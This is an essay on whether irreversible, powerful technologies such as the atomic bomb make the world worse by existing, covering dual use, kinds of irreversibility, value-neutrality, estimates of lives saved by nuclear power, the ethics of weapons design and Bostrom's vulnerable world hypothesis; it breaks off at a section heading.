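# Atomic bombs, Pandora's box and AI: whether irreversible powerful technologies make the world worse

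## What the question asks

Since 1945 scientists and philosophers have argued over whether an invention can make the world worse simply by existing, even if people mostly use it well or never use it at all. The argument began with the atomic bomb, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken it up. The idea conflicts with the ordinary way of judging an invention, which is to add up what people do with it. People use kitchen knives to prepare a great many meals and occasionally to stab someone, and hardly anyone concludes that the world would be better off without knives. A similar tally for the bomb would list two uses in war, both in August 1945, followed by decades in silos and submarines, and would leave out most of what people fear about it.

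The bomb differs from the knife in how much harm it can do at worst, how fast it can do it, how likely recovery is and how many people can cause that harm. A person with a knife can usually kill a few people at most. The Hiroshima bomb killed 80,000 people in an instant, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, and Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) puts the number of nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War at about 70,000. A knife attacker has to go from one victim to the next, which gives the others time to run, while a missile exchange could be over within hours. After a stabbing, a town still has its hospitals, courts and neighbours, but a large nuclear war could destroy these sources of help along with the victims.

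Far fewer people can cause harm with an atomic bomb than with a knife, because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to produce. Bostrom counts only nine states that possess such weapons. He also points out that the more damage a single incident does, the harder it can be to cause and still put civilization in serious danger. A verdict on the bomb therefore depends partly on how difficult the material is to make, which is a fact of physics that nobody chose.

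The atomic bomb went from idea to test in twelve years. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed by a newspaper report that Ernest Rutherford had called energy from the atom "moonshine", thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off further ones. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. Szilard, who had tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on the subject, turned to Albert Einstein, and in August 1939 the two warned President Roosevelt by letter. The United States then launched the Manhattan Project to build a bomb. Many of its scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would build one first, but they continued after Germany's defeat in May 1945. They tested a device at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. The Soviet Union,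 with help from spies inside the project, tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

### Dual use

Knowledge or technology that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends is usually called "dual use". Concern about dual use became prominent in the 1950s, with nuclear energy and atomic weapons, as Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) recount. European Union law distinguishes between civil and military purposes, and EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* lists computers, lasers and navigation equipment among the items that need an export licence. That distinction is more useful for controlling exports than for judging whether a use is good or harmful, because a terrorist attack with anthrax is harmful without being military, and an army may use a computer to run a hospital.

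The philosopher John Forge, in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (2009), argues that nearly anything could have some bad use, so counting everything that could be misused would make the category too large to manage. He calls an item dual use if weapons are not its main purpose and there is either a high enough risk that somebody will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that somebody will use it in an improvised one. The label therefore changes with time and place. For example, scissors are dual use between the airport security screen and the baggage hall, but not once their owner leaves the airport.

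Under this definition, nuclear physics is dual use but a nuclear warhead is not, because a warhead has no innocent main purpose to misuse. Forge classes all weapons innovation as bad, even when friendly states do it for their own defence, and he admits that he assumes this without arguing for it. Anyone who thinks deterrence (preventing an attack by making retaliation credible) has kept the peace will think the warhead itself has a good use, so classifying it already means taking a side in much of the dispute over the bomb.

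Ethicists also use a narrower phrase, "dual-use research of concern", for work whose misuse could be catastrophic. In the opening chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), Michael Selgelid gives the case of Australian scientists who inserted a gene into the mousepox virus, hoping to make mice infertile. The altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. The scientists published their methods in 2001, and the worry is that somebody could do the same to smallpox, against which vaccine is the only defence. If the worry is sound, an experiment meant for pest control gave people knowledge that could help them build a weapon, and the scientists cannot take that knowledge back.

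### Three kinds of irreversibility

Calling an invention irreversible can mean three things, and people often confuse them in arguments. *Permanence of knowledge* means that knowledge of how to make something is hard to erase once people have it. *Irreversible harm* means damage from which the world cannot recover, such as human extinction or a lasting collapse of civilization. *Lock-in* means that rivalry or dependence makes a technology too hard to give up, even though doing so is physically possible.

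The knowledge of how to make ammonium nitrate is permanent, but it doesn't threaten irreversible harm to civilization. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertilizer that is also used in home-made bombs, which can bring down a building. Making it takes only first-year chemistry, so Forge sees no point in trying to restrict the recipe. Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate the supply instead.

A technology can do irreversible harm even if the knowledge behind it doesn't last, though one has to go back a long way to find an example. Bostrom thinks the superior technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped drive the Neanderthals and the Denisovans to extinction. Stone toolmaking has since dropped out of ordinary life almost everywhere, and archaeologists who want to work flint have to teach themselves, but the extinctions have not been reversed.

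A country can remain locked in to a technology even while it loses expertise in it, as the United States did with nuclear weapons in the 1990s. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) describes how, after the Soviet Union fell, nuclear posts lost their appeal in the armed services, senior officials lost interest and the weapons laboratories lost experienced people. Critics at the time called this structural disarmament. But the United States remained committed to a large arsenal, and the government acted to reverse the decline. Drawing on earlier work by William Walker, Ritchie explains that established nuclear states find it hard to give up their weapons because the weapons become part of military doctrine, national identity and the country's standing abroad, and belief in deterrence becomes dogma. Giving them up is still possible, as South Africa showed when it dismantled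 the small arsenal it had built.

Most people assume that a technology is irreversible in the sense that knowledge of it is permanent. Bostrom, who pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn with no way of putting them back, writes that "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, dispute this. They concede that textbook physics will survive, but argue that designing a working bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot write down, as with riding a bicycle. If designers retire without training successors, that knowledge is lost, and a later generation would have to do something close to reinventing the bomb.

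MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is partly historical. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet scientists set out only to copy it, and they had Stalin's full backing. The copy took them four years, slightly longer than the original had taken the Americans, but they spent part of that time producing plutonium in a country ruined by the war.

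The case is persuasive as far as it goes, but four years is only a delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. Ritchie, who wants disarmament to last, accepts that a disarmed state determined to rebuild, whatever the time and cost, will probably succeed. It seems fairest to treat permanence as a matter of degree, which one could measure by how long it would take to relearn the skill. Relearning how to build the bomb appears to take years, which might give other states enough time to notice and respond.

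### Pandora's jar

People in these discussions invoke Pandora's box, but the Greek original differs from the version most of them have in mind. Hesiod's poem *Works and Days*, from about 700 BC, tells it as a story of revenge. Prometheus has stolen fire for humankind, so Zeus orders the smith-god Hephaestus to mould a young woman, Pandora, from earth and water. Other gods give her grace, fine clothes and a deceitful nature, and Hermes delivers her as a gift to Epimetheus, the brother of Prometheus. Prometheus had told him to refuse anything from Zeus in case it harmed people, but Epimetheus does not think of the warning and understands only when "the evil thing was already his". Pandora takes the lid off a great jar, and toil and sickness spread over land and sea. Only Hope stays inside, because Zeus has the lid stop her. Scholars usually trace the change from jar to box to a sixteenth-century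 mistranslation by Erasmus.

Adrienne Mayor, a historian of ancient science at Stanford University, reads Pandora as a manufactured device. In Rorotoko's *Gods and Robots* (2019), about her book of the same name, she dismisses the sentimental fairy tale and stresses that the original Pandora existed to carry out a single task. She suggested to Stanford News (2019) that one could call Pandora "a kind of AI agent", sent to infiltrate the human world and release the jar of miseries. The label is a stretch for a clay figure with a human voice, but the reading moves the fault from careless use to design. Better instructions might have stopped an innocent girl from opening a box, but if Pandora was built as a trap, the last good chance to avoid the harm came when Epimetheus could still have sent the gift back.

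Someone who calls an invention a Pandora's box is claiming that its release can't be reversed, that one person's act exposes everybody, and that understanding comes too late. A given invention may or may not fit those claims. The image also leaves out other points that matter just as much. Hesiod's jar holds only evils (and Hope, if Hope is a good), so there are no benefits to weigh against the harm. The stolen fire would be a better model of a dual-use invention. Hesiod also doesn't consider whether somebody else would have opened the jar if Pandora had not. His plagues make life permanently harder but leave people alive. Classicists still disagree about whether the jar keeps Hope safe for human beings or keeps it from them, so the myth leaves open whether anything can be done after the jar is opened.

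### Worse than what?

Whether the bomb made the world "worse" depends on which other world we compare it with, and people who argue about the bomb often have different ones in mind. They can therefore agree on every fact about 1945 and still reach opposite verdicts. For many Manhattan Project scientists, the alternative was a world in which only Hitler had the bomb, so an American bomb looked like protection. That comparison no longer applied after Germany surrendered in May 1945. An American bomb looks quite different compared with a world in which no state ever built one. Another possible comparison is with a world in which the bomb spread later. Bostrom reports the view that without spies the Soviet Union would have needed only another year or two to build a bomb, so perfect secrecy at Los Alamos would have achieved very little for anyone hoping to prevent a Soviet bomb altogether.

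The verdict also depends on when one makes it. Suppose a new technology has a 99 per cent chance of saving a million lives and a 1 per cent chance of killing a billion people. Beforehand it is a bad bet, because the expected gain is just under a million lives and the expected loss is ten million. Yet in 99 cases out of 100, people will look back, see a million lives saved and no disaster, and call the worriers foolish. Bostrom attributes humanity's survival of its own inventions so far to luck. If he is right, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weak evidence that building the bomb was a sensible risk.

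If the chance of disaster were only one in 20,000, the expected loss would fall to 50,000 lives, and anyone who judges by the expected outcome should welcome the technology. Anyone who judges by the worst case should still refuse it, since a billion deaths remain possible. Selgelid raises the same problem for scientists and editors when he asks whether they should publish a paper that has a good chance of great benefit and a small chance of causing disaster. Calculating an expected outcome requires a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for a catastrophe that has never happened. The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, but it would forbid a great deal of ordinary science. Forge refused to define dual use by the mere possibility of misuse for much the same reason.

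The answer also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom defines the devastation of civilization as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts longer than a decade. He separates this from existential catastrophe, which means extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future potential. If only people now alive count, extinction is roughly seven times as bad as the loss of 15 per cent. If future people count too, the gap is enormous, because humanity might recover from losing 15 per cent, while extinction would prevent all future lives. One can still condemn the bomb without counting future people. Selgelid mentions the vast resources that states have spent on nuclear weapons and could have used elsewhere, and the decades that people have lived under the threat of nuclear war. Both harm living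 people even if no one ever sets off another warhead.

Different answers to these questions lead to three positions. The first is that a powerful technology is a tool like any other, so only its uses can be good or bad. The second is that some inventions make the world worse just by existing, because they make possible a catastrophe that no number of good uses could make up for. The third is that the invention is coming anyway, so people can only choose who builds it, when, and with what safeguards.

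## The case that a powerful technology is a tool like any other

People who consider even the atomic bomb a tool can argue from what tools are, how past inventions have turned out, or how people solve problems. Each argument can be right or wrong independently of the others.

### Values in people and values in things

The *value-neutrality thesis* is the claim that technologies are neither good nor bad in themselves, and that only their uses are. The philosopher David Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, explains its appeal with the example of the aeroplane. Italian forces used aeroplanes to kill people in a war with the Ottoman Empire less than a decade after the Wright brothers first flew, yet few people blame the Wrights. Scientists and engineers sometimes cite the thesis to defend unrestricted research, and Rigley (2023), in *Oppenheimer As A Timely Warning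 to the AI Community*, describes it as a common defence of AI development too.

Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis. Heyndels finds that explicit defences are hard to find, with one clear exception, Joseph Pitt's *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). Pitt defines a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves that person to act. Artifacts don't endorse anything, so they have no values on this definition, and Pitt challenges anyone who disagrees to show him where the values are.

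Pitt's test case is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. The political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep buses, and the black New Yorkers who relied on public transport, from reaching the beaches. Other scholars have disputed the story. Pitt imagines looking for the racism on the blueprint. It gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing marks the first as a value and the second as plain engineering. If bus makers had responded by selling lower buses, the same bridges would have kept nobody out. Pitt allows that engineers weigh cost against safety, and that their products could be called value-laden for that reason. But people weigh such things in every decision they make, so he thinks this doesn't set technology apart. He also suspects that people blame machines to avoid blaming themselves.

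Morrow's version of the thesis applies more directly to the bomb. It holds that an invention can have bad results on balance only if people want something condemnable or do not know what they are doing. An invention affects the world only through people who use it or who react to its possible use. When the result is bad, the fault lies either in what users want, if they foresaw the result and went ahead, or in their ignorance, if they did not foresee it. Even the Nazi gas chambers might count as neutral on this view, because nobody would have built them without vicious aims.

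Morrow thinks the argument overlooks harm that people do together, knowingly, without wanting anything vicious. He starts from the idea that an invention reduces the money, time or effort needed to reach some goal. He imagines a theatre lover, Iris, who lives three hours from New York. A trip to Broadway takes her more than nine hours, so she settles for community theatre near home. When a fast train cuts the journey to one hour each way, she may start going to Broadway, though her tastes haven't changed. Anyone who knew her tastes could have predicted this, even though the train doesn't force her to go.

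The same mechanism can leave everyone worse off. Fishermen find it hard to empty a large fishery with traditional methods but easy with industrial equipment. Once enough boats take too much, a boat that holds back gives up its catch without saving the fishery. Morrow puts nuclear weapons in the same class. If no other country had an arsenal, a country could become a great power by building one, but when all the great powers built them, the chance of collective annihilation rose, even if no government wanted a nuclear war. A government that then disarmed alone would give up its own protection without removing the danger from the others.

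A defender of neutrality can answer that putting oneself first is itself a vice. Morrow replies that morality doesn't require constant sacrifice for the general good, especially when one person's sacrifice would achieve almost nothing. He adds that ordinary selfishness is so widespread that blaming it for an invention's effects is like blaming people's susceptibility to poison for the effects of a toxic insecticide. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, isn't fully persuaded, because a fisherman who understands how overfishing works and still overfishes seems to him to deserve some blame. The same must go for a government that understands an arms race and joins it. Danaher is probably right about blame, but an outcome that we can predict from how people ordinarily behave makes the world worse whether or not we blame them for it.

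Danaher also points out that the acts a technology makes easier can be good ones. Better monitoring technology, for instance, makes agreements easier to enforce. Satellites did this for arms control by letting the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile silos. Morrow's mechanism is therefore a way to work out an invention's effects, and it gives no general reason to expect those effects to be bad.

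Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, answers Pitt by explaining how to find a value in a physical object. He argues that an artifact embodies a value if it does a value-laden job, the job requires certain physical features, and nothing else reasonably explains why those features are there. City benches with high bars between the seats are an example, because the bars keep homeless people from lying down. Miller thinks this matters because a decision built into an object can keep affecting people long after those who made it have gone. Making the New York subway accessible to disabled people would now mean digging much of it up. As late as 2016, computers from the 1970s that ran on eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the American nuclear arsenal.

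Miller's test gives an uncertain result for a warhead. Only the aim of causing an enormous explosion explains the arrangement of its parts. But a general who relies on deterrence would say that the explosive power is there for safety, as the height of a sea dike is. Even if we knew which value the designers had built in, we would not know whether the world was worse off, because a weapon kept for safety can still be used in a war. Morrow's question about what people will do once they have the weapon is more useful here.

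These replies leave much of the thesis intact. Bombs have no desires, people remain responsible, and the effect of an invention depends on who has it and in what circumstances. Even Miller grants that a gun drifting in outer space is neutral. But an invention can make the world worse even if artifacts have no values. *All Technology is Value-neutral*, another defence of neutrality, holds that only persons have values and still concedes that not all technology is beneficial, which is all a critic of the bomb needs. Morrow, however, warns that rejecting neutrality doesn't by itself justify controlling research. Nobody can predict the distant effects of most inventions, and engineers who feared punishment for other people's misuse would stop inventing. Whether to leave invention alone therefore depends largely on how it usually turns out.

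### The track record

Defenders of technology can point to many fears about new inventions that proved wrong or much exaggerated. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who objects that writing will make people forgetful. In 1802 the cartoonist James Gillray drew vaccinated patients with cows sprouting from their bodies. Few people today would give up writing or vaccines.

It is hard to dispute that invention has done more good than harm overall. Bostrom, who wrote the best-known warning about dangerous inventions, calls its cumulative effect so far "overwhelmingly positive". The world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes, living standards and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. But invention left some people much worse off. Bostrom remarks that the ships and weapons with which Europeans crossed the oceans could count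 as a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, except that they destroyed other people's civilizations, in the Americas and Australia.

This record is good evidence that the next invention will not destroy civilization, but much weaker evidence about a long series of inventions. Suppose, for simplicity, that humanity has made 1,000 major inventions, that each had the same small chance of destroying civilization, and that none did. If that chance had been 3 in 1,000, the probability of surviving them all would have been about 5 per cent, so a cautious statistician could not quite rule out that rate. At the same rate, the probability of surviving the next 1,000 would also be only about 5 per cent. Someone who initially treated every possible rate as equally likely would, after seeing this record, put the probability of surviving the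 next 1,000 at about 50 per cent.

Real inventions also differ from one another far more than this calculation assumes. Margarine and the bicycle could never have ended civilization, so we can learn almost nothing from their success about inventions that could. Only a few past inventions are in that group, nuclear weapons being the clearest example, and that is too few to generalize from with confidence. No one would be left to record a failure, either, so survivors would see much the same history whether their world had been safe or just lucky. This problem also affects the record of the nuclear age.

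The record is much better evidence about harms that people can repair than about harms they can't. Doctors gave the anti-nausea drug thalidomide to pregnant women in the late 1950s, and thousands of babies were born with malformed limbs. Manufacturers withdrew it for that use, and governments made drug companies test new medicines more thoroughly. Societies have repeatedly released inventions, suffered from them and then learned to control them. That history justifies a strong presumption in favour of any invention whose worst outcome would leave people able to learn from it, which is true of most inventions. The presumption doesn't extend to inventions whose worst outcome would prevent that learning, since the learning comes after the harm.

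### Danger as a shortage of knowledge

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes an argument for progress that doesn't depend on past results. He argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they know how, so evils persist because people don't yet know how to remove them. He also thinks problems are inevitable, because nobody can foresee what the next ones will be. An asteroid, a new disease or an aggressive neighbour could arrive before a cautious society is ready. A society that slows its progress therefore keeps the problems it has and meets the next one with less knowledge and wealth than it could have had.

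Deutsch is right that stopping research isn't safe. A country that had given up research in 1900 to avoid its dangers would have faced the influenza pandemics of the following century without vaccines or antibiotics. He is also right that ignorance explains many past disasters that people at the time blamed on fate. His argument is weaker on timing, because a problem that can be solved in principle may still kill everyone before anyone solves it. The first atomic bombs fell in 1945, and no country yet has a reliable defence against a large missile attack. Bostrom thinks protection against nuclear weapons may never be possible.

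Deutsch offers a partial answer by weighing the finite harm an innovation can do against the unlimited good that may come of it. But he makes an exception for innovations that destroy the growth of knowledge, and that exception covers the inventions in dispute. Someone can accept what he says about ordinary technology and still want to avoid the few inventions that might end problem-solving.

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, turned this outlook into a political programme in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which lists Deutsch among its "patron saints". Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates. One enemy of progress, in his view, is the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back from an action until they have good reason to think it safe. He argues that slowing AI down will lead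 to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths a form of murder.

His argument identifies a real bias, which is that people killed by a new technology are easier to identify than people who died because a technology was never built. But if withholding a useful invention counts as killing, then so does releasing a harmful one, and we still have to estimate which would kill more. Andreessen invests in technology companies, including AI companies, so he has a financial interest in the answer. His best example is civilian nuclear power, which he thinks the precautionary principle wrongly held back. Researchers have tried to count the deaths both from using nuclear power and from holding it back.

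### The lives saved by nuclear power

Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that coal and gas plants would otherwise have produced the same electricity, and multiplied that electricity by the number of deaths each fuel causes per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours). The rates they used, mainly from European data, were about 28.7 deaths for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear power. These include deaths from mining, transport and waste as well as from the power station itself.

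Most of the result depends on the assumption that coal would have replaced nuclear power. Kharecha and Hansen assigned coal to every reactor that ran at more than 65 per cent of its capacity and gas to the others, which made the replacement about 95 per cent coal worldwide. If gas had replaced everything, the total would be roughly a tenth as large. Their reason for choosing coal is fairly convincing, since utilities built most reactors before 1990, when gas plants suitable for the same constant supply were not yet available. The death rates are less certain. The true rate for coal could be about four times higher or lower, so the total could be anywhere from under half a million to over seven million deaths.

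Against this, they count 4,900 deaths caused by nuclear power, a figure they suspect is far too high, because the United Nations committee on radiation could firmly attribute only 43 deaths to radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Fear of another Chernobyl may have done more damage than the accident. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports a preliminary study in which three economists found that the world built nearly 400 fewer reactors than forecasters had projected, and that each new plant could save more than 800,000 years of life.

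Sovacool and Monyei (2021), in *Positive externalities of decarbonization*, later built on the 1.84 million figure with ten hypothetical scenarios and a wider range of energy sources. They concluded that nuclear power saved as many as 42 million lives between 2000 and 2020. That is about two million a year, compared with Kharecha and Hansen's 76,000 a year for 2000 to 2009. Most of that gap must come from different assumptions, and the earlier figure is safer to use. Sovacool and Monyei credited hydropower with saving about as many lives as nuclear power, and other renewables with nearly as many. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* similarly concludes that giving up fossil fuels matters more for health than the choice between nuclear power and renewables. During most of the period that Kharecha and Hansen studied, though, wind and solar power were too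 small to replace reactors.

Kharecha and Hansen's estimate that nuclear power saved 1.84 million lives leaves out deaths from the spread of weapons material, including any in a nuclear war, because they saw no meaningful way to estimate them. Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues (2013), in *Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”*, objected that nuclear power saves lives only at high cost and with a greater risk of weapons proliferation. Their table of emissions included an allowance for cities burning in a nuclear war. Kharecha and Hansen's *Response to Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”* (2013) said this irrationally confused nuclear power with nuclear weapons, and argued that new reactor designs can largely solve the proliferation problem. They may be right about future reactors, but the 1.84 million lives were saved by older ones.

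### Reactors without bombs

Those benefits are hard to separate from the bomb, because both depend on the same chain reaction and some of the same equipment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the fissile isotope uranium-235. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and bomb-makers usually want about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for either use, and reaching the level a power station needs takes more than half of the enrichment work for a bomb. Some reactors run on natural uranium, but all uranium-fuelled reactors make plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract from the used fuel for new fuel or for weapons. India took the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

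Even so, only seven of the roughly thirty countries that operate nuclear power stations have nuclear weapons. The other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, have no nuclear power stations. Most countries with reactors buy enriched fuel from abroad and do no reprocessing, and international inspectors check that they aren't diverting material. Japan does enrich and reprocess, and owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, yet it has never built a bomb. It could build one quickly, so the separation between nuclear power and nuclear weapons depends on political choices that a later government could reverse.

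The bomb gave reactors a head start. Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942 as part of the Manhattan Project, and today's most common type of power reactor descends from one the US Navy developed for submarines. Without military money, nuclear electricity would probably have come later, and coal smoke would have killed some of the 1.84 million in the meantime. But the idea of nuclear power did not come from the weapons programme. In May 1939, before any government had a sizeable bomb project, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his colleagues in Paris applied for three patents on the chain reaction, two for producing energy and one for explosives.

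The benefits of reactors are therefore a reason to be glad that people discovered fission, but only a weak reason to be glad that anyone built warheads. States could scrap every warhead and keep their power stations running, partly on uranium from the warheads. From 1993 to 2013, Russia and the United States turned uranium from thousands of dismantled Soviet weapons into fuel for American power stations.

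Suppose, though, that reactors and the bomb had been inseparable, and that we credited the bomb with every life that reactors saved. Bostrom's threshold for devastating civilization, the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, would have meant about 800 million deaths in 1990. If the chance of a nuclear war on that scale between 1971 and 2009 was greater than about 1 in 430, the expected deaths from war exceed the 1.84 million lives that reactors saved. To argue that the bomb saved lives on balance, a defender would have to show that the risk was smaller than that, or that deterrence saved many more lives by preventing other wars.

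## The case that some inventions make the world worse by existing

Defenders of the bomb would win the argument about expected deaths if they showed that the risk of nuclear war was small enough. Some critics would still object, because they think that owning the bomb does harm, or that designing it was wrong, even if nobody ever uses it again. Others worry more about a later invention that might be just as destructive and much easier to use.

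### The bomb's chain of command

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) calls the atomic bomb "an inherently political artifact". He argues that anyone who owns the bomb needs a rigid, centralized chain of command that shuts out every unpredictable influence. No sensible government, for example, would let a submarine crew vote on whether to fire. Winner therefore thinks that even a democracy has no choice but to run its arsenal much as a dictatorship does.

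In practice, governments have controlled their nuclear weapons less tightly than Winner suggests. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who claims that for much of the Cold War the United States gave officers several levels down the chain of command the authority to launch. Otherwise, an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing the only leader able to order it. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three of the briefcases from which Soviet leaders could authorize a nuclear launch. Looser control made the weapons more dangerous without making control over them more democratic, because nobody had elected the officers either.

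Winner has identified a harm that exists even in peacetime. Citizens of a nuclear-armed country have no say in a decision that could kill most of them, and no reform could give them one, because leaders might have only minutes to decide. But Britain and France have had the bomb for more than sixty years and still hold free elections, so a democracy can apparently confine this kind of undemocratic command to its armed forces. The harm is also small compared with a nuclear war, and if deterrence has prevented even one large conventional war, that would easily outweigh the harm.

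### Designs that outlast the emergency

John Forge's definition of dual use assumed that all weapons innovation is bad, a view he argues for in *The Case Against Weapons Research* (Forge 2014). He rejects what he calls the standard justification for weapons, defence and deterrence, as a reason to design new ones. The atomic bomb first drew him to the subject. Its designers had Nazi Germany in mind, and many were dismayed when the United States dropped it on Japan.

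Galliott and Forge (2021), in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, disagree about whether engineers may design weapons that choose their own targets, and Forge's side of the exchange contains a short version of his argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Harming people is wrong unless one has good reason to believe that it will prevent at least as much harm.
2. The same condition applies to giving people the means to harm.
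3. Anyone who designs a weapon gives people the means to harm, because killing and injuring are what weapons are for.
4. People can copy a design many times over, in places and decades that the designer cannot foresee.
5. A weapons designer therefore never has good reason to believe that the design will prevent at least as much harm as it causes.
6. So it is wrong to design weapons.

The history of two rifles supports the claim about copying. A carbine that Paul Mauser designed in 1898 was the standard German infantry weapon at the start of the Second World War. Killing squads used it to murder at least a million people in the Soviet Union, long after Mauser's death. Mikhail Kalashnikov began work on his rifle in 1941, the year Germany invaded his country. At least ten countries have since made tens of millions of them.

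A defensive war is the hardest case for Forge. He thinks Soviet factories were right to build T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion. But Soviet troops later used T-34s against protesters in East Germany in 1953 and revolutionaries in Hungary in 1956, so he treats making a weapon differently from designing one. Suppose a country's guns cannot pierce an invader's tanks. On Forge's view, its factories may keep making those guns, but its engineers may not design a better one. Few people would accept that if the invader meant to exterminate the population. Forge can't avoid the problem by condemning all war, because he says in his book on the subject that he makes no pacifist assumptions. Nor can he make an exception for defensive weapons, because he denies in *The Morality of weapons research* that any weapon is inherently defensive. He does say there that his account is not "absolutist", which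 suggests some room for exceptions, but in the exchange with Galliott he concludes that a moral person has to stay out of weapons research.

The argument also has a gap between its fourth and fifth steps. Forge shows that a designer can't expect a weapon to have *only* justified uses, but his own principle requires only that the weapon prevent at least as much harm as it causes. The T-34 probably passes that test, because the crackdowns in East Germany and Hungary killed a few thousand people, while the German invaders killed millions of Soviet civilians and the tank helped to stop them. Forge could answer that nobody could have known this when the tank was designed, but nobody could have known the opposite either. He settles the doubt by holding that people are to blame for harm they do and not for harm they fail to prevent, so a designer who is unsure should do nothing.

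Jai Galliott, who has worked on military ethics for several armed forces, thinks the opposite. He argues that people with the skill and resources to prevent harm ought to use them, and that an engineer who withdraws may leave the job to a less scrupulous firm. He adds that bans can backfire. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits tear gas in warfare, so soldiers may shoot people they could have driven away. He also objects that Forge's reasoning would condemn cars, because they kill people too. Forge has a good answer to that, since cars are not made for killing, but he has no equally good answer for the engineer whose country faces a massacre.

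Forge's argument therefore doesn't justify a complete ban, but he is right that designers should consider everything that may happen to a design after the emergency ends. Nuclear weapons still exist eight decades after Germany's surrender. The bomb is harder to copy than a rifle, because much of the skill is tacit, but a single unjustified use can kill far more people. Forge's principle doesn't depend on scale, so he would forbid both. To show that a few inventions belong in a separate category, we have to consider how much damage they can do and how many people could use them to do it.

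### The urn and the easy bomb

In Bostrom's urn of inventions, white balls are beneficial and grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. Humanity has drawn many of both but, so far, no black ball.

To illustrate a black ball, Bostrom changes one fact of physics. Suppose Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and each explanation would have spread the secret further. Even if he and Einstein had convinced President Roosevelt to close every university physics department, the displaced students and professors would have wondered what was so dangerous. Some would have worked it out, and a few of those would have told friends, if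 only to show off. Physicists abroad would have made the discovery for themselves.

After a few cities were destroyed, governments would probably have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries. Enforcing that would have taken networks of informers, constant police raids and perhaps execution on the spot for anyone who hid a battery. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and the explosions stop only when the survivors are too poor to make a bomb. Their descendants would face the same danger as soon as they relearned how to make sheet glass and generate electricity. Bostrom counts the real atomic bomb as a grey ball because it is so much harder to make.

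His *vulnerable world hypothesis* generalizes the story. It is the claim that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world order with three features:

- States cannot police their territory well enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. No state manages to prevent every murder, for example.
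- No reliable body exists to solve global problems when countries think their vital security is at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely for money, power or comfort, and a few, the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means at least 15 per cent of humanity dead, or world output more than halved for over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world output by at most 15 per cent. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic changes in government, and many people would accept such changes to prevent a catastrophe far short of extinction.

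He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization could survive by leaving the default condition in time. The hypothesis is very hard to test, because a century without disaster is compatible with a black ball still in the urn. It is more useful for asking how an invention might cause devastation.

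### Four kinds of vulnerability

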